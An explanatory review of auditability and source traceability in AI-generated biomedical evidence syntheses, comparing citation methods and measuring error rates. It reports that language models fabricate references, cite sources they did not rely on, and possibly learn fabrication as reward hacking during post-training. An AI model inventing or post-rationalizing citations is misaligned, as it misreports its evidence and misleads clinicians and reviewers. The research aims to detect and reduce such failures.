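# Auditability and source traceability of LLM-generated evidence syntheses in biomedical research

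## What an evidence synthesis is and what it takes to trace a conclusion to its source

An evidence synthesis is a report that gathers the studies on a question and draws an overall conclusion from them. Doctors and health agencies rely on such reports because single studies are often small and their results often conflict. The World Health Organization has based guidelines on breastfeeding and malaria on syntheses from Cochrane, an international non-profit network of researchers, health workers and patients. Since late 2024, systems built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have also produced such reports within minutes. Statements in these reports usually link to published papers.

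The most demanding form of evidence synthesis is the systematic review. *Chapter I* of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an attempt to collect all the evidence that fits criteria set beforehand, using explicit methods that the reviewers write down in a protocol before they begin. This guards against bias, because reviewers who choose their rules after seeing the results can unintentionally choose ones that favour one answer. A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol.

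### The steps of a systematic review

Each step of a systematic review leaves a record that somebody else can check. One example is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which examines how often medical authors misrepresent the sources they cite.

An evidence synthesis begins with a question and rules for which studies to include. Baethge and Jergas accepted studies of medical writing from any year and in any language, but excluded those that looked only at how other authors had cited one particular paper, because these could have skewed the result. They registered their plan on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, so a reader can compare it with the finished article and look for changes. They disclose one such change, dropping a planned measure (the share of articles with at least one error) because many studies did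 not report it.

The next step is the search. Under Cochrane's standards, as summarised in a guide from the business school HEC Montréal, reviewers should document the databases, search terms, dates and people responsible, and should rerun the search within 12 months before publication. Baethge and Jergas searched PubMed and Web of Science up to 1 October 2023, and their article appeared almost 22 months later, in July 2025. Because they give the search date, a reader can see the gap and look for newer studies.

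Screening reduces the search results to the studies that meet the rules. In this case, at least two people independently went through 5,094 records, read 52 reports in full and kept 18 new studies, which joined 28 from an earlier review to make 46. Reviewers usually present such counts in a flow diagram, which *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) includes in its reporting format for systematic reviews. The counts don't show whether a reviewer wrongly discarded a study, so a checker also needs the list of excluded reports and the reasons for excluding them.

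Reviewers then extract data, which means copying each study's methods and results onto a standard form. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Chapter 5* of the Cochrane handbook, treat this form as the record of where the review's data came from and what decisions were made along the way. Where an item calls for judgement, they want the extractor to copy the relevant words from the study and note their location. Cochrane's *Data collection form template* has a column for recording the location by page, paragraph, figure or table. Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* also requires two people to extract outcome data independently, since one person's error would otherwise carry through to the conclusion.

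The reviewers also rate each study's risk of bias, or how far its design could have distorted its result. For a randomized trial, Cochrane's tool covers randomization, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, outcome measurement, and selective reporting of results. Under each heading, the reviewers describe what happened in the trial, often with a quotation, so a checker can dispute a rating without rereading the whole trial report.

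If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers pool them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the results. In the common "random-effects" version, each study has the weight 1/(s² + τ²), where s is the standard error of that study's result and τ² is an estimate of how much the true results vary between studies. More precise studies get more weight, but when the results differ widely, τ² is large and the weights become more equal. An outsider can quickly repeat the calculation if the review gives each study's result, its standard error and the formula. Baethge and Jergas repeated their own meta-analysis with other standard formulas, and the estimates changed by −0.1 to +1.3 percentage points.

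Last, the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as a whole. Most use GRADE, which has four levels from high to very low. They consider risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, imprecision, publication bias, and indirectness (a mismatch between the studies and the question). Under the Cochrane handbook, a serious concern lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. Baethge and Jergas applied GRADE informally and arrived at "moderate to high", even though the studies they included varied a great deal. A stricter reader might have lowered the rating by another level, and can argue for that because the review gives its reasons next to the rating. According to *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, reviewers should report in such detail so that users can judge how far to trust a review and others can replicate or update it.

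### Reports written by language models

An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It stores what it has learned in billions of numerical parameters, with no index of the documents behind each fact. An LLM working from memory can write a sentence about a drug and add a reference, but it produces both by prediction.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds documents related to the question and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model can then draw on those passages and cite them in its answer. A basic RAG system searches once and answers within seconds or a few minutes.

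A deep research agent repeats the process. The LLM plans a search, reads the results, revises its queries and searches again before writing a long report with citations. Wong, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Research Agents* that a run typically takes 5 to 30 minutes. They asked OpenAI's agent for new biomarkers that predict which cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. The agent first asked which cancers and biomarkers they had in mind, then took under eight minutes to return a table of evidence with references. The researchers checked every citation against the original publication and found no errors, though they warn against expecting this of every task or system. Agents can also write and run software (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*), so a number in a report may come from the agent's own calculation and not appear in any paper.

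The result can look much like a systematic review and differs mainly in how it was produced. A typical agent does not publish a protocol, and its user cannot easily tell why it preferred some sources to others. Wong and colleagues also point to the agents' dependence on open-access material, which leaves out papers behind a paywall. In one test they describe, agents from OpenAI and Perplexity could find eligible studies for a review of myopia risk and extract descriptive data fairly accurately, but no agent in the test could carry out a genuine meta-analysis. Newer models have since replaced those products, so the test is a poor guide to what agents can do now. But a more capable model does not automatically keep a list of the studies it rejected, although developers could build an agent that does.

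### From a conclusion back to a table

Suppose a report concludes that "drug X lowers systolic pressure by 5 mmHg". (Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading.) The drug, the trial and the figures here are invented. The sentence has a link to a trial, and the trial's article contains this table:

| Group | Participants | Mean change in systolic pressure | Standard deviation |
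|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 100 | −13 mmHg | 10 mmHg |
| Placebo | 100 | −8 mmHg | 10 mmHg |

The table doesn't report the number 5, so the reader has to subtract one group's change from the other's: −13 − (−8) = −5. The standard error of that difference is √(10²/100 + 10²/100), or about 1.4, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.2 to 7.8 mmHg for the reduction. Li and colleagues tell reviewers to look for these inputs (the number of participants, the mean and the standard deviation in each group) when an outcome is a measurement.

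If the 5 mmHg came from several trials, the path is longer, running from the sentence to the pooled estimate, then to each trial's result, the extraction form, and finally a table in each article. Researchers often publish one trial several times, perhaps as a conference abstract and then as two articles. Li and colleagues say reviewers must link these reports and treat them as one study, using clues such as the trial's registration number. Otherwise the average counts the same patients twice, even though every link in the report leads to a real publication.

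Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, separate three questions that a reader might ask about a citation: whether the cited work is real, whether it supports the statement that cites it, and whether it is good enough for the reader's situation and the decision at hand.

For drug X, a reader can check that the cited article exists in a minute by looking up its identifier and comparing the title and authors. Checking that the article supports the claim takes longer, because it depends on how the claim is worded. If the report had said that the drug lowers pressure by 13 mmHg, it would have cited a real article and a real number from the right table, but the claim would still be wrong, because pressure fell by 8 mmHg in people who took no drug. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, nearly all the citations from most models led to real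 publications, but of 4,649 real citations from three models, only 37% fully supported the claim and another 47% partly supported it.

Whether the evidence is adequate depends on who is asking. If the trial enrolled people aged 40 to 60 and lasted eight weeks, the claim is well supported, but the trial is weak evidence for a doctor who wants to treat an 85-year-old for years. The trial's design also matters, for instance whether the staff who measured blood pressure knew which patients were taking the drug. The evidence may also be out of date, because the journal may have retracted the article or a larger trial may have found no effect. Cochrane requires its reviewers to look for retractions and corrections, and in November 2026 it announced on its *We change lives* page the handbook's first chapter on "living" reviews, which reviewers update as new evidence appears.

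Traceability means that a reader can get from a claim to the evidence given for it. Peng and Feng distinguish a path that merely exists from one that the intended reader can follow with reasonable effort. For most patients, a link to a long article behind a paywall exists but is too hard to follow. A report as a whole is auditable if an outsider can check its claims with much less effort than it would take to redo the work. Some researchers try to measure this difference in effort formally. A report can be traceable without being auditable. If it makes 300 claims and each takes 20 minutes to trace, the check takes 100 hours. An auditor also needs the search and screening records, because following links cannot reveal a trial that the search missed.

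Neither property makes a conclusion true. If the blood pressure monitors in the trial of drug X were faulty, a conclusion can be traced perfectly to a wrong number. Baethge and Jergas similarly note that an author of an ordinary article can correctly report a source that is itself invalid. Conversely, a model sometimes states a correct fact from memory without giving a source.

### How often human authors make these mistakes

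Human authors are the natural baseline for AI-written reports, and they make many mistakes. Researchers who study the problem separate two kinds. A citation error, or reference error, is a wrong bibliographic detail, such as a misspelled name or an incorrect page number. A quotation error is one of content: the source does not say what the author claims. ("Quotation" here covers any statement with a reference, whether or not it repeats the source's words.)

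The best pooled figure for errors in bibliographic details comes from Cochrane's *Technical editing of articles before they are published in medical journals*, which covered 66 surveys of reference accuracy and found a median citation error rate of 38%, but its searches ended in 2007. Many of these errors do little harm, since a reader can usually find a paper even if an author's name is misspelled. References to papers that do not exist are far rarer but increasing. The latest rate comes from Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

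Errors of content matter more, and several reviews have estimated how often they occur. Besides the Cochrane review and the 2025 analysis, the main ones are *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) and *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017).

| Review | Studies | Quotation errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (searches to 2007) | 66 | 20% (median) |
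| Jergas and Baethge (2015) | 28 | 25.4% |
| Mogull (2017) | 15 | 14.5% |
| Baethge and Jergas (2025) | 46 | 16.9% |

The fall from 25.4% to 16.9% comes from a change in counting. Authors often cite the same reference more than once. If an article has 10 references, cites each twice and makes five errors, the error rate is 50% per reference but 25% per quotation. Mogull showed that earlier reviews had mixed the two. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated their 2015 data with the new method, the 25.4% dropped to 17.0%. They found no improvement over the four decades their studies cover.

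About half of the errors in the 2025 analysis (8.0% of all quotations) were major, meaning the source did not support the claim at all. An early study found authors who stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Another 7.8% of quotations contained minor errors. For example, one author wrote of "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Secondary quotations, in which the author cited a review for a finding from an earlier study, made up 5.3% of the total.

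Error rates varied widely across studies, and a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The rate was only slightly lower in journals with a high impact factor. None of the 46 studies measured how often authors leave out a reference that a claim needs.

These figures are hard to compare with those for AI. In *OpenBioRQ*, the cited paper failed to support the claim in 11% or 16% of cases, depending on which of two language models acted as judge, and the closest human figure is the 8.0% for major errors. But the AI agents were working on unsolved questions, where a paper that fully supports a claim may be hard to find, while most of the human figures come from ordinary research articles and from human raters. The categories also differ, because the judges in *OpenBioRQ* rated nearly half of all citations "partial", and a human rater might have passed many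 of these as correct.

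## How reports are linked to their sources, and what each kind of link guarantees

The way software links an AI-written report to its sources determines which errors the software rules out and which ones a reader still has to look for. The model may have written the references from memory, or a program may have copied each quotation directly from the cited article. Reports made in these two ways can look the same to a reader, with a linked number after every sentence.

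A link can assure readers of four things: that the source exists, that it contains the quoted text, that it supports the claim, and that it helped produce the claim. Software guarantees one of these "by construction" if its design makes that assurance hold every time, however badly the model performs. Support is the hardest to guarantee, because it depends on what the claim and the source mean.

### References from memory

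In the simplest method, the model writes the references from memory along with the answer, without consulting any documents. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on attributing sentences to sources, calls this direct model-driven attribution. A model can often reproduce a famous reference correctly because that reference appeared many times in its training data. But the references aren't checked against a library catalogue, so the title, authors and identifier may not belong to any publication.

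A developer can add a program that looks up each identifier in PubMed and deletes those it cannot find. This check establishes only that each remaining identifier belongs to a real paper. The model never received the article's text, so any quotation or number it attributes to the article also comes from what it learned in training.

### Citations written while reading

In retrieval-augmented generation, the software can number the retrieved passages so that the model can cite them as it writes. For example, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told their models to answer only from five numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one passage number, and reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. In a finished product, software would turn each number into a link to its source article.

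A cited source is sure to exist if the software rejects any citation number that is not on the list of sources the search fetched. Models do not always follow the required format. When Qwen2.5, a small open model, answered 414 questions about web texts, only 291 of its answers followed the one-citation rule. Khan and Bhuyan discarded the rest, but a commercial product would have to repair them or prompt the model again.

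A citation number at the end of a sentence also doesn't show which part of the sentence the source supports. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The model cited sources for the word "novel" and for the title, but none for the answer, "three months". *SciTrue* (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026) describes a system that links each component of a scientific claim to its own source. If a report stated that drug X lowered blood pressure by 5 mmHg over eight weeks in people aged 40 to 60, a reader could check the effect, the duration and the age range separately. In a human evaluation of 300 attributions, the system substantially outperformed search-based models from OpenAI and Perplexity, though those models are now old.

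### Citations added afterwards

Other systems look for sources after the model has finished writing. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes the usual steps. Software searches for documents related to the question and the finished answer, then a model compares the answer with those documents and edits whatever they do not support. RARR, an early system of this kind, works on text from any model and is designed to keep as much of the original as possible.

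When a system writes a claim and then searches for a source to cite, the source exists because the search found it. But Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design because the claim came first. They point out that a system that retrieves documents before writing can still have this problem if it searches separately for sources to cite after completing the answer.

Finding sources after writing the text is a particular worry in an evidence synthesis, because someone who writes the conclusion first can find papers that agree with almost any conclusion. This is one reason systematic reviewers set their inclusion rules in advance. An editing step that changes the text to fit the evidence reduces the problem if it works well.

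### Which order works best

Two experiments that directly compared the methods give only limited support for the idea that a citation written along with the text is more accurate than one added later.

Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, took questions that patients or relatives had posted on a health forum and matched each with a hospital discharge summary from a similar case. Clinicians marked the sentences in each summary that were essential to an answer. On 100 test cases, three open models answered in at most 75 words and cited sentences by number. The researchers scored the citations with the F1 measure, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of cited sentences that were essential and R is the share of essential sentences that the model cited.

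| When the system chose its citations | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| After writing | 47.7% | 51.8% | 47.7% |
| During writing | 43.7% | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| Before writing | 40.6% | 42.2% | 42.2% |

Citing after writing scored highest with all three models, but only narrowly with Llama 4. That model cited more of the essential sentences this way (47.6% against 41.8%), but also more that were not essential. Choosing evidence before writing probably scored low more because of how the sentences were selected than because of the order. The model received only the sentences that software picked as most similar to the question. Most of the 29 teams in a 2025 competition on the same data also selected sentences first, but used language models to do it.

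The score measures only which sentences the model cites. In Llama 4's highest-scoring case, a relative asked why an 88-year-old woman had received antibiotics. The model cited the right sentences and correctly answered that she had pneumonia, but added that this was "shown by a chest x-ray that indicated low oxygen levels". Staff had ordered the x-ray because her oxygen was low, and an x-ray cannot measure oxygen.

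*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared adding citations while writing an answer with adding them afterwards, using four datasets and mostly a small Llama model. Two specialists from a university library judged that all claims had proper support in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and in 69% of those with citations added during writing. They found "hallucinated" citations in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second. The raters also counted real sources from outside the dataset's reference collection as hallucinated, so these percentages are not rates of invented papers.

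Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards in high-stakes fields such as medicine. However, their averages combine methods that differ in more than timing. The closest match is between the two basic retrieval systems:

| Dataset | Correctness, citing during | Correctness, citing after | Coverage, citing during | Coverage, citing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
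| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

"Correctness" is again an F1 score, and "coverage" is the share of expected citations that appear in the answer. Citing during writing scored higher on correctness on three of the four datasets, while citing afterwards scored higher on coverage on all four. The coverage figures are hard to interpret because Saxena and colleagues define coverage and recall in nearly the same words but report different values for them.

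On the scientific papers, the closest of the four to biomedical reports, the order made almost no difference. Retrieval mattered far more, raising correctness from about 2–3% to 27–28%. On ALCE, however, correctness for citations added afterwards was 88% without retrieval and 34% with it, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that retrieval is the main driver of quality.

### Whether the source produced the claim

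A citation can be correct even if the model never used the source. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved documents states that it is Berlin. The model may take the answer from the document, or it may recall the answer from training and cite the document because the two match. The output is identical in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization.

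Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the system had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A reference that a model generates from memory cannot be faithful in this sense.

We cannot tell from the output alone why a model cited a document, so Wallat and colleagues changed the input. They asked Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer with citations, a question. They then pasted a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into another document and asked the question again. A model that relies on the content of its sources should have no reason to cite the altered document, but Command R+ cited it in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had rated it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

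*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the 57% as an upper figure for current RAG systems in general, but that number is the highest of three results for one model on one dataset.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with smaller models and added a control. They measured how often a model cites the document without the planted words, and subtracted:

effect of planting = P(cites document | words planted) − P(cites document | no words planted)

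The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. The baseline model cited these in 100% of cases without the planting and in 79% to 90% after it, so the planting does not explain the high rate. The 55% in the original experiment is hard to interpret for the same reason.

The control rate for relevant but uncited documents is zero, so the effect is real. The effect was 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and 2.9% on web texts. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available.

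Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that, once the words are in the document, a model that cites it may instead just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this happened. The models they used are also far smaller than those behind current commercial research agents.

They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the base model, and one did slightly worse on the web texts. The test would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points. The lack of improvement makes sense because the training reward did not depend on whether the citation was right. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding a penalty for citations that follow planted words.

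*The Deterministic Horizon* proposes a more direct measure of a document's effect, which compares how likely the model is to make claim *c* with and without document *d*:

CAS(d, c) = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed)

Suppose a model states in 95 of 100 runs that drug X lowers blood pressure when it has the trial's article, and in 90 of 100 runs when it doesn't. The score is 0.05, so the article made little difference. The measure works less well if several documents contain the same fact, because removing one of them changes little even if the model relied on it. This often happens in medicine, where reviews repeat the results of trials.

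A reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true may not care how the model produced it, as long as the source supports it. Faithfulness, meaning that the model based the claim on the source it cites, matters more when the evidence changes. If a journal retracts a trial and the article is removed from the model's sources, a model that based its claim on the trial should drop the claim, but one that generated the claim from its training data may repeat it and cite something else.

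### Pointers to exact text

A model that retypes a quotation can alter it. The programmer Simon Willison describes a remedy, Matt Yeung's "Deterministic Quoting", in which software copies quotations from the source so that the model cannot change them. Anthropic later built a similar function into its API, which lets other companies' software use its Claude models.

According to *Citations*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude's citation function, the developer supplies the documents and the software splits them into sentences. Claude writes its answer and marks, in a standard format, which sentences each part relies on. Ordinary software then converts these marks into locations in the documents and copies out the text. In one example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the link for "green" covers the first 20 characters.

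In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation stated that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". A reader can therefore be sure that the quoted words are in the file the developer supplied. If that file was a preprint or a badly converted PDF, the wording of the published article may differ.

The precision of the pointer depends on the document's format. For plain text it is a range of characters, but for a PDF it is only a range of pages, along with the quoted text. The function cannot cite images or scanned documents without extractable text. This limits its use in medicine, where survival curves and meta-analysis charts are usually figures and many older papers exist only as scans. Developers can also divide a document into their own blocks. If they made each row of the table from the trial of drug X a block, the claim of a 5 mmHg difference could link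 to both rows.

Not every statement is linked to a source. In an example from Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a guide for developers, a customer of a fictional pet shop asks for a tracking number. Claude cites two sentences from the shop's help pages on when tracking numbers arrive, then adds without a citation that the order probably hasn't shipped yet. This is an inference, and inferences are often the most important conclusions in an evidence synthesis. Developers who use the citation function to extract data must also check that each field has a value and a citation, because Anthropic guarantees neither.

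A link to an exact quotation does not guarantee that the source supports the claim. For example, a report could mistakenly claim that drug X lowers blood pressure by 13 mmHg because it ignores the placebo group, and still quote the relevant table row accurately. The link also does not prove that the model based the claim on the quoted passage. The main benefit of exact quotations is that they make claims faster to check. If they cut the time per claim from 20 minutes to two, checking a report with 300 claims takes 10 hours instead of 100. However, a reader who looks only at the quotation can miss a qualification elsewhere in the article.

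### Links to analysis code

Some numbers in a report come from the agent's own calculations. Kosmos, an agent that analyses datasets and searches the literature, links such results to the code that produced them. If the system has stored the code, data and software versions, an outsider can rerun the analysis and check whether it gives the same number. If software automatically inserts the code's output into the report, readers can be certain that the number came from that code.

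The analysis can still be wrong. In the trial of drug X, the correct standard error is about 1.4 mmHg. An agent might wrongly treat the 200 participants as a single group and calculate 10/√200, or about 0.7 mmHg. The code would run without an error and give the same answer every time, but the confidence interval would shrink from 2.2–7.8 to 3.6–6.4 mmHg. Only someone who reads the code and understands the statistics would notice. The text may also overstate the result, for instance by calling a correlation an effect.

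### Claims fixed before writing

In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such problems by settling the content of each claim before the model writes anything. Their method, which they call claim-locked reporting, starts from a structured record of results already computed or extracted.

One program turns the record into a list of claims. Each entry stores the numbers, the direction of the effect, pointers to the evidence and the strongest wording allowed. A second program checks every claim against fixed rules for common statistical mistakes, and a third weakens or removes any claim that breaks a rule. Software then inserts the numbers and effect directions into the report, and the language model writes only the sentences that connect them.

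The worked example comes from a brain-imaging study of 428 people. Obese and normal-weight participants differed in 10,041 connections between brain regions, but only 8 differences remained after the analysis adjusted for body mass index (BMI). BMI had defined the two groups, so the label "obese" added almost no information beyond BMI. A model writing freely could report the first number accurately and still imply that obesity has an effect of its own. In the locked version, both numbers belong to a single claim, and the rules forbid phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

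Fan and colleagues ran each method several times on the same evidence and compared the numbers in the resulting reports. They used Jaccard overlap, which is the count of distinct numbers that appear in both reports divided by the count that appear in either. If one report contains 5, 10 and 100 and the other contains 5, 8 and 100, the overlap is 2/4, or 50%.

For the brain-imaging reports, the overlap was 98.5% with claim-locking and 85.0% when the software fixed the claims but let the model write out the numbers. It was 61.1% when the model chose which numbers went into a fixed template, and between 15.2% and 32.3% with methods that only instructed the model or checked its text. For short summaries of 200 clinical trials, the overlap was 100% with claim-locking and 79.5% with the template.

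A report can be consistently wrong, so the researchers also had people check whether a sample of the trial summaries preserved the direction of the effect. Of the 116 claim-locked summaries that stated a clear direction, none reversed it. This was expected, because the software carried over the correct direction from the record. The other methods reversed the direction in 5.6% to 14.3% of summaries, which is more striking because the models had been given the same record.

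Claim-locking cannot correct an error in the record, such as a number that an extraction program took from the wrong column. Somebody also has to write the rules for each field of research. The trial experiment left out all trials that found no significant difference, which are common in medicine and easy to misreport as evidence that a treatment has no effect.

*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) describes a less strict approach. The AI agent that drafts a text must show how each claim relates to its evidence while the authors can still revise the claim, the evidence or the wording. This can expose weak support, but it relies on the authors to act on it.

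### DeepER-Med, from question to linked report

DeepER-Med, a research system from the US National Institutes of Health and partner universities, is an example of how these choices apply in medicine. In *DeepER-Med*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) follow the question of which signs of macular telangiectasia type 2, a disease of the central retina, appear earliest on eye scans.

GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, first breaks the question into smaller ones about which kinds of scan doctors use, what each scan shows, and which of these signs come first. For each smaller question, the system searches sources such as PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov. If a question depends on how medical concepts relate to each other, the system first adds search terms from a database of such relationships. It then screens the results for relevance, strength of evidence and quality of methods. If it finds no good evidence,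 it queries Google's Gemini model, but keeps the answer only if documents from the databases later support it.

Gemini then writes a short answer and a longer report. The software retrieves each reference from the databases by its identifier, so the model cannot invent an entry in the reference list. The final answer in the example cites four papers. It names several early signs, including thinning of part of the retina, and gives a PubMed number for each group of findings.

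The links lead to whole papers, so a reader still has to find the relevant passage. The model also assigns the identifiers to sentences, and the origin of the reference list does not guarantee that it assigns them correctly. An expert and another AI model reviewed the example, but it still contains the phrase "punctuation hyperreflective dots", where "punctuation" is presumably a small mistake for "punctate", or point-like. Quoting the paper next to the sentence would have made the mistake easier to spot.

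Eleven experts wrote 100 research questions and rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them. They gave DeepER-Med's references the top rating for relevance on 81 questions, compared with 59 for the best of three commercial systems as of December 2025. The gap in accuracy was smaller, 77 compared with 69.

Wang and colleagues also tried the system on eight real cancer cases. Its conclusions matched those of the hospital's specialists in seven. However, the clinicians considered the evidence complete in only five, because the system had missed relevant earlier studies in the other three.

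### The guarantees compared

In this table, "yes" means the software always ensures the property under the given condition. "No" means the property may hold, but a reader has to check.

| Type of link | Source exists | Quoted text is in the source | Source supports the claim | Source produced the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference from memory | No | No | No | No |
| Citation written while reading | Yes, if software accepts only retrieved sources | No, the model may retype it wrongly | No | No |
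| Citation added afterwards | Yes, if it comes from a search | No, unless software copies it | No | No, the claim came first |
| Pointer to exact text | Yes, as a file the developer supplied | Yes, as the text of that file | No | No |
| Link to analysis code | Yes, if the system stores the code and data | Yes, for numbers that software inserts | No, the analysis or wording may be wrong | Yes, for numbers that software inserts |
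| Claim-locked reporting | Yes, as an entry in the evidence record | Yes, for the numbers in the record | Only in part: numbers and directions match the record, which may be wrong | Yes, for the locked content but not the connecting sentences |

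## References that do not exist

When a model writes a reference from memory, the source may not exist. Tests in 2026 found that models, including some that OpenAI and Anthropic released that year, still invent many of the references they write this way. Journals also publish far more references to non-existent papers than they did in early 2023, although nobody has established how many of these came from AI.

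### Why models invent references

An LLM generates references as it generates any other text, by predicting likely words. References follow a rigid format, and each part can be plausible by itself: the names of people who work in the field, a journal that covers the topic, a recent year. Models can often reproduce famous references, but if only a few papers cite a trial, the model may have learned only part of the reference, and it predicts the rest.

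The errors fit this account. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models biomedical passages with one reference removed and asked them to supply it. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically, the model got the first author right and invented the others. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for computer science references. About 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, a year the models' training data barely covered.

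Training may also reward fabricated references. Developers first train a "base" model to predict text, then adjust it in post-training to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Raters who don't look up the references can't tell false ones from real ones, so an answer with many references may score well either way. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this idea on open models, for which both the base and post-trained versions are available. Base models fabricated 4.8% of their citations, and post-trained models fabricated 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

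Naboulsi also trained a simple model to score citations on surface features alone, not on whether they existed. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. But Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions that most encouraged it, and it did not. The results would look much the same if post-training simply made models better at doing what users ask, including providing sources. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect.

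### How often they do it

The first widely cited figures come from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 did not exist. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that 47% of the references in medical content from ChatGPT were fabricated.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) is a much larger audit, covering 69,557 citations from ten models in four fields, including biomedicine. Software searched for each citation in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored the match out of 100, mostly on the title. The share of citations scoring below 80, which the paper calls "hallucinated", ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

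Those rates are probably too high. Most of the failures scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for 75 citations in that range, it judged 71 to be real. With a pass mark of 65, the rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%. But some prompts gave the model a list of real papers to choose from, which makes it less likely to invent one. When models had to answer from memory, the rate under the stricter pass mark was 55.0% for "seminal" papers and 74.1% for recent ones.

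Naser also reports that none of the models gave a formal citation in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for one, and concludes that asking for citations causes the fabrication. However, the instructions for those questions told the models not to cite specific papers, authors or references. The result therefore shows that the models followed this instruction, but not what they would have done without it.

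Real references tend to recur across attempts, while invented ones vary. The databases contained 16.5% of the titles given by only one model, 87.4% of those given by two, and 95.6% of those given by three or more. When one model was asked the same question three times, the databases contained 88.9% of the references that appeared at least twice. If the calculation included the prompts that supplied a list of papers, it overstates the benefit of keeping only repeated references, because models that choose from the same list will often agree. This filter also favours highly cited papers. The real papers in the audit had a median of several hundred citations or more, while a typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. An evidence synthesis also has to include small, rarely cited trials, many of which this filter would discard.

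Naser left out the largest models. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) tested three well-known chatbots in March 2026 on neurocritical care, the treatment of patients with life-threatening brain conditions. Seifi and Seyfi switched off web search, asked each chatbot for ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics, and told it not to fabricate any. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

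| Model | Any error | Reference does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |
| All three | 55.0% | 28.3% |

The share of fabricated references was highest (50%) for brain monitoring with several instruments, a topic with no large trials, and lowest (6.7%) for blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, a topic with several. This would fit models reproducing well-known papers where they exist and inventing references where they don't, but there were only 30 references per topic.

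In the broadest test of recent models, Topaz and colleagues collected 24,518 responses in April and July 2026 from models without web search. Overall, 55.4% of responses named a paper that does not exist. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of cases. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate overall, with every detail correct in 54.6% of its responses, followed by GPT-5.5 with 48.1%.

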